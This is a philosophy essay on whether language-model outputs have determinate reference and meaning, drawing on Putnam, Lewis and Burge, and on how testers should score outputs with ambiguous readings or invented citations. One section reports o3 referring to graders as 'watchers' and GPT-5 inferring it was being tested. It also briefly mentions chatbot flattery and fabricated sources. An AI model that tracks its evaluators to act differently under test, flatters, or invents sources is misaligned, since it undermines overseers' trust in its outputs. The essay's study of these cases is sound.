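Putnam gave a proof that incompatible interpretations of what words refer to can fit equally well. Suppose a language has names for three cities and a few predicates such as "is in Spain". We shuffle the cities, sending Madrid to Paris, Paris to Rome and Rome to Madrid. Each name now refers to the city its old referent was sent to, so "Madrid" refers to Paris. We change the predicates in the same way. "Is in Spain" used to apply only to Madrid, so it now applies only to Paris.

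| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Madrid is in Spain" | Madrid is in the set {Madrid} | Paris is in the set {Paris} | True |
| "Paris is in France" | Paris is in the set {Paris} | Rome is in the set {Rome} | True |
| "Rome is in Spain" | Rome is in the set {Madrid} | Madrid is in the set {Paris} | False |

Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, give the general recipe. Let π be any shuffle of the objects. If a name used to refer to *a*, it now refers to π(*a*). If a predicate used to apply to the things in a set *F*, it now applies to the things in π(*F*), the set we get by shuffling every member of *F*. Since π never sends two objects to the same place,

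π(*a*) ∈ π(*F*) if and only if *a* ∈ *F*

Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. Relations such as "is north of" work in the same way, with pairs of objects instead of single ones. A sentence built from simpler ones with "not" or "and" keeps its truth value because that value depends only on the truth values of its parts. "Everything is *F*" keeps its truth value because the shuffle leaves no object out. There are five alternatives to the usual interpretation with three named cities, and 3,628,799 with ten.

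Putnam extended the argument to other possible worlds. In a world where Madrid belongs to Portugal, "is in Spain" doesn't apply to Madrid on the usual interpretation, so on the shuffled one it doesn't apply to Paris. The sentence "Madrid is in Spain" is therefore true in exactly the same worlds on both interpretations. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume, both interpretations give the sentence the same content. The shuffle then leaves open only what the words refer to. Philosophers who think the proposition contains the city of Madrid itself would disagree.

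Donald Davidson thought this kind of indeterminacy was harmless. In his example, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. He compared choosing between this interpretation and the usual one to choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade, where we only have to pick a scale and keep to it. But if nothing excludes the shuffled interpretations, there is no fact about whether Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, and theories of reference have nothing to explain.

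### Whether text alone makes matters worse

This problem seems particularly bad for a model trained only on text. The proof shows that even a training text containing every true sentence and no false ones would not determine whether "Madrid" refers to Madrid or Paris. A person can go to Madrid and point at it, but pointing didn't help Quine's linguist distinguish rabbits from their parts. At best, contact with things rules out the wildest interpretations and leaves others that are harder to tell apart.

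A few examples may make up much of the difference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained on text had recovered the main geometry of colour space, meaning which colours resemble which. In a study by Patel and Pavlick, language models could match their structure to the real one after a few examples. This suggests that text had supplied the relations between colours and the examples only had to connect those relations to the colours themselves. Many current chatbots also learn from images, which give them such examples.

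Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that systems trained on images also face the inscrutability of reference. In his example, a system that learned the label "wolf" only from photographs of wolves in snow came to apply it to snowy landscapes. But this problem is easier than Quine's, because testing the system on a photograph of a wolf on grass would show whether it was responding to wolves or to snow, whereas no photograph could show a live rabbit without its parts.

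### Meaning as inferential role

Perhaps the mistake is to expect meaning to come from reference. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "aphid-sized accordion" means something although there are no such accordions. They also note that a postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. Roughly, people call something a postage stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, everyone could tell at once that they could buy stamps with them.

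Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, or how it relates to other concepts, and that reference is one optional part of this role. They think models can learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. On their view, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out what its words mean, and can't work this out from its architecture and training data.

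The conceptual role account doesn't exclude the shuffled interpretations. If "Madrid is in Spain" implies "Madrid is in Europe" on the usual interpretation, it also does on the shuffled one. A defender of the account can reply that the role is the meaning, so nothing is missing. That reply is least convincing for names such as "Madrid". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory based on inference has to connect meanings with the world, for example through someone pointing and saying "this is a cat".

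Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the role theory fails even for "and", where it seems safest. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model always makes the right inferences with "and". But an AND-gate, an electrical circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high, has the same structure, and it might be part of a representational system or just an electrical panel. They conclude that "and" means conjunction only if the strings on either side of it express propositions, and they deny that a model's outputs express propositions.

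The case against structure is even stronger than their example suggests, because the same gate can also compute "or". It depends on whether a high voltage stands for true or for false:

| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low, high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
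| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

Piantadosi and Hill could reply that a single gate is too small a system, since they say that the symbol AND means conjunction only if it interacts in the right way with symbols such as TRUE and FALSE. But if we swap true and false throughout a whole system of logic, every "and" becomes an "or" and vice versa, and all the truth tables still match. We can exclude the swapped reading because people put sentences forward as true. Somebody who asserts "Madrid is in Spain and Rome is in France" is mistaken, because one half is false. The meaning of "and" therefore depends on what people do with whole sentences as well as on the structure of the truth tables.

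The AND-gate shows that structure isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a model's "and" is meaningless. To conclude that, Hattiangadi and Schoubye also need their earlier argument that the sentences on either side of "and" have no content. If those sentences get their content from the history of their words, then "and" joins two propositions and meets Hattiangadi and Schoubye's condition.

### Causes, natural properties and charity

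An obvious objection to the shuffled interpretation is that a chatbot's use of the name "Madrid" traces back through earlier uses to the city itself, as a person's does. Putnam's answer, which philosophers call the "just more theory" reply, is that this explanation only gives us more sentences to interpret. Suppose a chatbot adds, "'Madrid' refers to the city that caused people to use that name." If we reinterpret "caused" and "refers" along with everything else, this sentence is also true when "Madrid" refers to Paris.

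Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, objected that Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint is. A correct interpretation must conform to the constraint itself, not just make a description of it true. Button and Walsh explain the objection with a reinterpretation that swaps cats and cherries. If causation determines that "cat" refers to cats, someone who reinterprets the word "causation" has misinterpreted it. Lewis accepted that a sceptic can always ask what the words in the latest answer refer to, and so can never lose the debate, but he didn't think this made the sceptic right.

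A chatbot would do badly in a debate about what its outputs mean, since anything it output in its defence would be more text to interpret. But the causal connection between Madrid and the chatbot's training text doesn't depend on any sentence that describes it.

Causal links still leave some interpretations open. Rabbits and their attached parts affect us together, just as water and oxygen do in Ostertag's example. Numbers don't seem to cause anything, so, as Button and Walsh observe, it is much less obvious what makes "27" refer to 27. This problem arises for mathematics textbooks as much as for chatbots.

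Lewis himself thought that the correct interpretation gives words natural referents as far as possible while also making our theory of the world largely true. Natural classes, such as the class of silver things, reflect real similarities, while most classes are arbitrary collections. One of his examples of a poor referent is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. This constraint concerns the things we refer to and requires nothing special of the speaker, so it could apply to a model's words as easily as to a person's.

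This constraint doesn't exclude the shuffle of the three cities. After the shuffle, "is in Spain" applies only to Paris, but so does the ordinary English predicate "is in France", which is just as natural. "Is north of" now relates Rome to Madrid, Rome to Paris and Madrid to Paris. Another natural predicate, "covers a larger area than", relates exactly the same pairs if we go by the official city limits. "Paris is north of Madrid" could therefore mean that Rome covers a larger area than Paris, which is also true.

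The constraint works better when the language covers more of the world. Suppose we shuffle the same three cities and leave everything else unchanged. "Is in Spain" then applies to Paris, Seville, Barcelona and everything else in Spain except Madrid. That collection is plainly unnatural. Since a chatbot's training text covers an enormous range of subjects, few shuffles are likely to keep all its predicates natural.

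But Lewis gives no way to measure naturalness, and two interpretations might be equally natural. He accepted that some words have more than one equally good referent, as Hartry Field had argued about Newton's word "mass". In the 1970s Lewis doubted that any method could objectively settle whether "gavagai" applied to rabbits or to brief stages of rabbits, though his later view favours rabbits.

Another proposal is to use the principle of charity to choose between interpretations. If charity only favours interpretations that make a speaker's beliefs true, it can't exclude the shuffled ones, because the same sentences are true on all of them. It may help to favour interpretations on which the speaker knows more, as Cappelen and Dever do. Quine recommended a kind of charity for translating "gavagai". He thought the linguist should assume that the speaker, like her, believes in rabbits rather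 than only in rabbit parts, because this makes conversation easier. But he considered this only a practical reason, and thought there was still no fact about which translation was correct.

Interpreting a chatbot charitably could also hide its mistakes. If a chatbot produced the sentence "Madrid is in Portugal", we could make it true by taking "Portugal" to mean Spain. Hardly anyone would do this, because the sentence is in English and the chatbot uses "Portugal" in the ordinary way elsewhere.

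### Parity with human speech

If none of these proposals works, the problem affects human speakers too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Quine's claim extends to translating a language into itself. When a neighbour says that there is a rabbit on the lawn, her behaviour is consistent with her referring to undetached rabbit parts, yet we take her to be talking about a rabbit. Indeterminacy therefore gives us no special reason to doubt that "rabbit" refers to rabbits in a chatbot's text, and a reader may interpret the word there as they would in the neighbour's speech.

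This also causes trouble for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argue that because any set of marks has infinitely many interpretations, a speaker's intentions must select one. An intention to talk about bats can do this only if it is already about bats, and we can shuffle the referents of concepts as easily as those of words. Lewis took the main lesson of Putnam's argument to be that our intentions can't make our theory of reference true, since they would be more theory to interpret. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that concepts get their reference in some other way, perhaps through causal contact, and that words get theirs from concepts. They would then have to explain why the words in a chatbot's output can't get their reference the way concepts do.

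The parity argument answers an objection, but it doesn't establish that the output means anything. If an ant's trail happened to spell "rabbit", a reader could also apply the word to rabbits. The argument assumes that the chatbot's text is in our language, so that we can interpret its "rabbit" with our own. We know that the neighbour learned English from other speakers. She also meets Quine's standard for successful communication, which requires smooth conversation, predictable reactions and coherent, plausible testimony. A chatbot's words come from English speakers too, and it meets much of this standard, though if it only writes, it has few reactions other than words.

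Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, draw a different lesson from "gavagai". They argue that ChatGPT's ability to produce English doesn't show that it has our concepts. They also argue that we should demand more evidence of shared concepts from AI than from people, because people share bodies and experiences. They compare the case to an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist, who both use "motion" but understand it too differently to discuss it usefully.

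This is a good reason not to assume that a model will apply a word to new cases as we would. But such differences can show up in behaviour, as when an image classifier labels a snowy field "wolf". Researchers can look for them, and finding none would be evidence that the model shares our language. Whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts is a different problem, and having a body doesn't solve it.

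Some philosophers think that the thesis that reference is radically indeterminate refutes itself. *Does the indeterminacy of reference rest on a mistake?* (2025) gives the example that "London" might refer to a dormant volcano in Africa instead of a city in England. Explaining this possibility seems to require referring to the city and to the volcano, which the thesis implies we can't determinately do. The paper replies that such objections misdescribe the thesis, either by treating it as relying on determinate reference or by confusing it with the claim that there is no such thing as reference.

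Putnam's proof partly supports this reply. All sentences, including those that contain the word "refers", keep their truth values after a shuffle as long as we reinterpret that word too. A statement of the thesis could therefore be true even if its names had no unique referents. But the thesis would still be hard to believe, because it implies that speakers don't know what their own words refer to. Simon Blackburn and John Searle made a similar objection to Quine.

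A critic of chatbots can avoid these problems by claiming that only a model's words are indeterminate. That claim doesn't refute itself, because the critic's own words would still have determinate referents. But the critic then has to identify something that makes people's words refer determinately and that models lack. The naturalness of the referents can't make the difference, because rabbits are equally natural whether a person or a chatbot is writing about them. If determinate reference requires direct contact with the referent, our own uses of "Aristotle" are indeterminate too, because none of us has met him.

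## When a model uses words differently from its community

We can interpret a chatbot's words as we would a neighbour's only if the chatbot uses them in much the same way, and sometimes it doesn't. People also use words oddly, and theories on which the community determines what words mean usually treat such uses as mistakes rather than as the start of a new language.

### Arthritis in the thigh

In the standard example, from the philosopher Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979), a patient knows a good deal about his arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. But he also fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

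Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. His body, his experiences and the words he has heard are the same, but doctors and dictionaries there also apply "arthritis" to various ailments outside the joints. When he says he has arthritis in his thigh, he is using the word correctly. In our community the man has a false belief about arthritis, but in the other he has no beliefs about arthritis, because nobody there has taught him a word for it. Since only other people's usage has changed, Burge concludes that what the man says and thinks depends partly on other people.

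Someone could reply that the patient always meant something broader by "arthritis" and was right about his thigh. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, accepts that this reply is consistent but points out that it would require us to reinterpret what a great many people say. The reply also fits badly with how the patient reacts. If he had meant something broader, he should have told the doctor that they were talking about different things.

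Åsa Wikforss objected that the imagined community could be our own in the future, after doctors discovered that arthritis also affects ligaments. The two communities would then have different theories of one disease, and the word would mean the same in both. Sawyer replies that Burge stipulated that "arthritis" correctly applies only to joints, and that Wikforss confuses what the patient's contemporaries can know with what is true in the example. This meets the objection to the example, but in real cases nobody can stipulate which situation we are in.

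A speaker can also use a word oddly because they have an unusual theory about what it refers to. Burge later imagined a man who can recognise sofas but suspects that they are religious artefacts. Sawyer contrasts him with someone who calls large armchairs sofas and so has only a partial grasp of the concept. Both still use the word with its public meaning. We have more reason to recognise a new meaning if a speaker consistently applies a word to different things than the community does and wouldn't withdraw it when corrected, like the owner who calls an aardvark "Napoleon".

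### "Watchers" and "Redwood"

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some use familiar words strangely there. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that during one stage of o3's training, the model used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more frequently, and increasingly used them to refer to whatever might be checking or grading its work. Across five test scenarios, the model also used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Commenters on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* put the highest rate for "Redwood" at 0.35 uses per 1,000 model tokens.

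The evaluation group METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that someone was testing it but named the tester as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that was not testing it. OpenAI leaves open whether this is a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. As with the patient, either the model has a false belief about Redwood Research or it means something broader by the name.

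"Watchers" and "scoreboard" don't require new meanings. A student might call the examiners watchers, and the context would show whom she meant. But theories of reference disagree about "Redwood":

- If a name keeps its reference along a chain of use, as Kripke and Koch hold, "Redwood" refers to Redwood Research, and "Redwood wrote this test" is false if someone else wrote it.
- If a name refers to the dominant source of the information connected with it, "Redwood" may refer to nobody here, because the information comes from many different evaluators.
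- If an output gets its meaning from the internal state behind it, as Coelho Mollo and Millière allow, and training selected that state for tracking evaluators in general, the sentence may mean that evaluators wrote the test, and so be true.
- If words need a communicative intention, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, the sentence means nothing.

Burge's example suggests we could gather evidence by telling the model that another organisation wrote the test. We could then see whether it withdraws the name, as the patient withdrew "arthritis", or keeps using it for the new organisation.

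The comments on *The unintelligibility is ours* quote a stranger case, in which o3 wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One commenter thinks o3's style drifted because nothing in its training favoured ordinary English. Another, who had studied o3's reasoning, compares its earlier style to hasty phone notes that only their author can read, and says the extreme repetition came almost entirely from later safety training. Published extracts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain the same kind of vocabulary. A third commenter, who had read reasoning from many other model families, including Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, found nothing comparably strange.

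According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, notes on an interview with one of the researchers, these words change meaning with context and never settle into a stable dictionary. This counts against treating them as a private code. "It" and "thing" also change with context, but in ways that readers can learn. If "illusions" follows no such pattern, it has no regular use that could give it a new meaning. On a community theory, the model has then either misused the English word or produced a meaningless string.

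### Why nobody corrects the reasoning

The patient's doctor corrected him at once. When a program rewards only a model's final answer, nothing corrects the words that come before it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this kind of training sets no upper limit on how far a model's writing can drift from human writing. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of written examples does set one. They define drift as

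LD(π) = E[D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

where P gives the probabilities of human texts in response to a prompt x, π gives the model's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. E averages the result over prompts.

Drift in this sense needn't involve any change in meaning. Suppose that programmers say "merge" 90% of the time when they add code to a project and "land" the other 10%, and that a model reverses these figures. The divergence is then

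0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

although both words mean what they always did. Sullivan and Koller's example of "Claudish", the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is similar: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." It is an awkward way to say that only owners can merge, but it is English.

They also describe a case that does seem to involve meaning. A small model working on a problem about dog grooming wrote about the cost of the dog when it was calculating the cost of the grooming. We might say that "the dog" had become the model's shorthand for the grooming if it did this regularly, but if it did so only once, it is simpler to say that it wrote something false.

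To measure drift, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school mathematics. They trained each model five times on written examples and five times on final answers alone. They then showed parts of the written reasoning to other models, without the question, and asked them to guess the final answer. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after training on final answers alone, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference, apparently because it could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn when to stop. Separate runs of Llama trained on final answers also had more trouble following one another, as did those of Gemma, even though they had started from the same model and practised on the same problems. Each run had drifted differently, so no group of speakers shared the new usage.

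Sullivan and Koller also argue that if a model wrote the faulty reasoning people usually give for a hard problem, and then gave the right answer, the meaning of the reasoning must have changed. This doesn't follow, because the model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it wrote. A student who writes nonsense and then copies the right answer from a neighbour hasn't given her words new meanings.

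A model's use of a word can change without becoming private, as happened with "wait". Models often write it before they reconsider a step, and *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces where they got it. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released its whole training history, "wait" appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 model tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after a later stage whose data included written reasoning. Training on final answers then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7. In 17 of 18 cases where a model didn't already use the word, it was still almost absent after such training.

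Kou and colleagues also inserted errors into correct reasoning and checked whether "wait" or a similar word followed. After training on final answers, OLMo-3's use of these words distinguished errors from correct steps better, but the model also produced them more readily in general. This affects what a reader can infer from "wait" but doesn't give the word a new meaning, just as a nervous teacher who says "wait" after every line on the board still means what other people mean by it.

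### Words that models coin

Models also pick up new words from one another. MoltBook is a forum with over 170,000 registered AI agents, some of which founded a religion there. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* that "crustafarian", a name for followers of that religion, spread to more than 80 sub-communities and that over 521 agents adopted it.

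The agents introduced "crustafarian" with English sentences about the religion, and later agents could take the word from earlier posts. An account based on chains of use can therefore treat it much as it treats a word that people coin, even though no human use fixes what it refers to.

Lin and colleagues doubt that such words acquire settled meanings. For each of MoltBook's first eight weeks, they represented every word by the words that appeared near it, and they measured how far these representations moved from week to week. The average movement was 0.226 on MoltBook and 0.120 on Reddit, a forum for people. The correlation between the size of a word's movement in one week and in the next was 0.313 on Reddit. On MoltBook it was 0.167, no higher than they would expect if the weeks had come in random order. They suggest that human members remember earlier conventions, while conversations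 on MoltBook don't change the models behind the agents.

The evidence that age doesn't explain the difference is weaker. A new Reddit community had a correlation of 0.082 in its first eight weeks, lower than MoltBook's, although its weeks did differ from a random order. A word's neighbours can also change because the subject changes. "Crustafarian" first appeared near "tenets" and later near "scripture" and "taoism". The agents may have begun to compare their religion with others while still meaning the same thing by its name.

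### Alien contents

In all these cases, we can at least suggest an English paraphrase. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) ask what would happen if no paraphrase were possible. Suppose that people in a town are dying younger and nobody knows why. A program searches hospital records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and identifies a common factor, which it flags in some patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which we could name. But if it cut across categories such as disease and violence so thoroughly that no human expression captured it, the program's output would have alien content.

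More radically, a machine's outputs might not describe things at all. Cappelen and Dever imagine a program that redesigns its own maps until they no longer resemble anything we would call a map. They add that GPT-3 could be using English sentences to express contents of its own, rather than what those sentences mean in English.

Donald Davidson's work suggests that we could always translate such a system's outputs if they had content at all. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might see that a system was sorting things intelligently but have no categories matching its own. Davidson's method also starts from a speaker's beliefs and desires, which a machine may not have.

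Cappelen and Dever propose two ways to communicate without translation. One is bridging, in which we find a content of ours that is related to the machine's. "I am in pain" and "ouch" differ in meaning, but someone who had only reports and no exclamations could communicate fairly well by treating "ouch" as a report. The other is integration, in which we adopt the machine's content ourselves. We could introduce "gloobish" to mean "having whatever feature makes the program's red light flash", but we would learn nothing new about the feature. Cappelen and Dever would prefer "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, with our deference to the machine explaining why it does. Burge's patient uses "arthritis" in this way. His reliance on other people helps to explain why his word means arthritis, but the word doesn't mean "whatever doctors call arthritis".

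Whether people could defer to a machine in this way depends on what gives its outputs their contents, and Cappelen and Dever think this could be alien too. They argue that metasemantic facts are contingent. An internalist account would be true of English if its speakers ignored the history of names and refused to let experts correct them, so a different account could be true of a machine. Perhaps the meaning of GPT-3's output "snow is white" depends partly on how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores pages.

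If contents can be fixed in unfamiliar ways, there is a danger that anything could count as meaningful. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs, conventions or links to earlier speakers, Alex answers that those matter only for people, and that rocks mean things by the position of their quartz crystals. To exclude the rock, Cappelen and Dever ask what contents are for. Names, for instance, help us pass on information about distant things, which explains why it makes sense for a causal chain to fix their reference. Nothing similar explains why quartz crystals should fix what a rock says. A program that guides an economy might have contents fixed in an unfamiliar way if those contents helped us assess how well it did its job.

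This answers Alex only where the machine's contents do something that ours also do. As the contents become more alien, there is less to distinguish them from no contents. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a similarity at a more general level, but they accept that there may not be one. The Common Crawl example is also unconvincing, because a library's purchases determine which books a student reads without changing what she means by "snow".

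Cappelen and Dever return to alien content in *Going Whole Hog*, in a chapter they call speculative. The rest of the book assumes that ChatGPT's words have their familiar meanings. If an output is in English and its words come from English speakers, we need a specific reason to think that those words mean something else.

### How model text changes the community

Language models also influence how people use words. *Technohybridism* cites estimates that people used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by late that year models had helped to write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases. It also cites a 2026 preprint by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of language models had become more common in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT, and that people adopted a chatbot's choice of words after brief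 exposure to it.

These studies measured how often people use certain words, not what they mean by them. Someone who now says "delve into" where she used to say "look into" hasn't changed the meaning of either phrase. But people and later models now learn partly from text that models wrote. Kou and colleagues found that 13 of 14 models that hadn't used "wait" began using it after developers trained them on written reasoning. A word can therefore pass from people to a model, from that model to another, and back to people.

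Earlier uses fix the meaning of later ones, so this doesn't make the community's role circular. But a model's mistakes can eventually change the standard by which we judge them. Suppose that chatbots began telling people with sore thighs that they had arthritis. The first such outputs would be false. If patients repeated them, and doctors and dictionaries eventually adopted the usage, English speakers would become the community that Burge imagined, and the same sentence would be true. In between, there might be no fact about which meaning the word had. *Technohybridism* stresses that a model's phrasing has no authority of its own and changes a norm only if people and institutions take it up. The community would still have fixed the new meaning of "arthritis", even though chatbots prompted the change.

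The case is less clear if only models take up a new use. Suppose models came to use "Redwood" for any evaluator in reasoning that other models learned from. In an answer to a user, the name should still refer to Redwood Research, since the answer is in English and the user knows the name from other people. In text that only models read, the name would more plausibly mean what models use it to mean, provided that their usage was regular and they corrected departures from it. A community theorist who denied this would have to explain why only people can belong to the community.

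## Scoring an output as true or false when its content is in doubt

People who test chatbots have to mark outputs true or false, although philosophers don't yet agree on what gives those outputs content. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the outputs are meaningless, then none of them is true or false, and the marks must record something other than truth or falsity.

### Marking text that may be meaningless

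On their view, a marker can assess only ersatz meaning, which depends on pretending that a competent English speaker wrote the text. If Sita finds an ant's trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window", she will take "bat" to mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which comes to mind, though she will agree that the trail itself means nothing. Marking a chatbot's output "false" then means that a reader who pretended in this way, and believed what she read, would believe something false.

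A reader still has to decide which meaning to pretend the output has. The rule that Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply to the answer about flying mammals is to choose the reading from which she can expect to learn the most. Suppose that a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −1, and that the reader thinks the sentence is 95% likely to be true if it is about animals and 1% likely if it is about equipment. The expected values are

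animal: 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90

equipment: 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98

so she should read it as being about animals.

This rule works for a reader, who chooses a reading before she knows whether the sentence is true. A marker who has already looked up the facts knows which reading is true, and that reading will always seem to offer more knowledge. If he applied the rule then, he would count every ambiguous sentence with one true reading as a correct answer. He should choose the reading before checking the facts.

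The pretence also explains how people learn from outputs. When we interpret a person, we assume that she is rational and cooperative, and we use the topic, the conversation so far and our general knowledge to work out what she meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a chatbot doesn't mean anything by its outputs, but that the same clues often lead us to true beliefs. They leave open how this produces knowledge if it isn't testimony, and whether people who mistake the outputs for assertions lose their justification for relying on them. The mistake need not prevent learning, since a caller who takes a recorded announcement for a live receptionist can still learn the shop's closing time from it.

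Stone and Stojnić extend their point about false replies to other complaints about chatbots. ChatGPT called one of Guinzburg's essays "a stunning piece", and we can call this flattery only if we know that the words praise the essay. Similarly, if we accuse a chatbot of fabricating a quotation, we accept that a better output could have referred to a real text and described it accurately. They warn that if we restate every such complaint as a claim about what readers come to believe, we may conclude that all meaning, including that of human speech, depends on the interpreter. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye can avoid that conclusion, because they think that human speakers' intentions give their sentences content.

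The dispute over whether outputs have determinate content seldom affects how they are scored. Both sides would score ChatGPT's assurance that it was reading "every word" as wrong, either because it was false or because it would give a reader a false belief.

### Several live readings

Sometimes the question, the rest of the output and the system's records leave more than one reading possible. A marker can then check the sentence on each reading. It counts as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and unsettled otherwise.

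Suppose a chatbot outputs "There is something in the boot", and nothing shows whether "boot" means footwear or the luggage space of a car. The marker thinks there is an 80% probability that it means the luggage space.

| Something in the footwear? | Something in the car? | Score on all readings | Score on the likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | No | Unsettled | False |
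| No | Yes | Unsettled | True |
| No | No | False | False |

Using the likeliest reading always produces a verdict, but it can make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose 100 outputs are ambiguous in this way: 60 are true on both readings, 10 are false on both and 30 are true on only one. Checking all the readings shows that between 10% and 40% of the outputs are false. If the likeliest reading is the true one in 20 of the 30 disputed cases, using only that reading gives an error rate of exactly 20%. If the marker's 80% estimate for the likeliest reading is right, he marked about 6 of those 30 outputs on the wrong reading, and he can't tell which. If nothing settled the reading of a disputed output, it had no correct verdict.

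"Unsettled" can therefore mean either that the marker doesn't know which reading is correct or that no reading is correct. Stone and Stojnić would usually expect the first, and a marker who can examine the model may learn more. The score is the same either way, but the reason is worth recording.

The method resembles supervaluation in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010) describes a version for names that refer to nothing. A sentence counts as true if it is true on every way of completing the interpretation so that each name refers to something. Similarly, "Either there is something in the boot or there isn't" is true, although neither half is settled. The marker also has to keep to one reading at a time throughout a passage. If the output continues "The boot needs new laces", he shouldn't check the first sentence against the car and the second against the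 footwear. This mistake is easy to make in a test that splits a passage into separate claims.

### Papers that don't exist

The columnist Ezra Klein reported that when he asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children, it gave him almost a dozen options, "all of them real". Stone and Stojnić point out that he was checking whether the names referred to anything. Chatbots' references have often failed that check, sometimes in court cases and government reports.

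Suppose a language model outputs the sentence "Halvorsen and Pike (2019) found that naps improve memory", but no such paper exists. On one view, the sentence is false. Aristotle held that if Socrates doesn't exist, "Socrates is well" and "Socrates is sick" are both false, and negative free logic counts all simple sentences with empty names as false. On another view, the sentence is neither true nor false. If a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence says, a name without a bearer leaves the sentence incomplete.

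A different approach treats the name as belonging to a story. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is true that in *The Lord of the Rings* Gollum hates the sun, although Gollum doesn't literally exist. Braun's *Empty names, fictional names, mythical names* distinguishes fictional names such as "Sherlock Holmes" from mythical ones such as "Vulcan", the name of a planet that astronomers wrongly thought orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. Salmon's *Fiction, Myth, and Reality* uses "myth" for a mistaken theory that people have believed. But unless the user asked for something like a spoof article with footnotes, an invented citation is more like Vulcan than Holmes, because nobody has invited the reader to pretend.

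The choice can greatly change an error rate. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, of which six are true, one is plainly false and three are about the findings of an invented paper.

| Treatment of the three claims | True | False | No value | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4/10 = 40% |
| No value, left out of the total | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1/7 ≈ 14% |
| No value, kept in the total | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1/10 = 10% |
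| True in the chatbot's story | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1/10 = 10% |

The last treatment does not work for factual answers, because whatever a chatbot made up about its invented paper would be true in the story. Giving the claims no truth value creates a bad incentive, because the chatbot could reduce its error rate to zero by replacing its one false claim with a fourth claim about an invented paper.

A scorer can avoid most of the problem by listing the claims a reader accepts by trusting the citation. "There is a 2019 paper by Halvorsen and Pike" is false whichever of the literal views is right, since even a logic that allows empty names can deny that their bearers exist. "Naps improve memory" doesn't mention the paper and may be true. Only the claim about what the paper found is hard to score as true or false. It is therefore best to count invented sources separately and report that number beside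 the error rate.

Before calling a source invented, the marker should also check whether it is a garbled reference to a real one. If the title, journal and findings match a paper from 2018, the output probably cites that paper with the wrong year.

### What factuality tests do

Most tests of long answers split the text into short claims and check each one. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe Claimify, a system that checks each sentence for ambiguity before splitting it. The test is whether a group of readers would probably agree on the correct interpretation, given the question and the context. If not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. Metropolitansky and Larson say that earlier methods either ignored ambiguity or were designed as if context could always resolve it.

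Discarding a sentence can waste information. One of their examples mentions "hydrogen and biofuels as alternative fuels for transportation and industry". This could mean that people are developing both fuels for both purposes, or hydrogen for transport and biofuels for industry. If people are developing both fuels for both purposes, the sentence is true on either reading, and a marker who checked both readings could score it.

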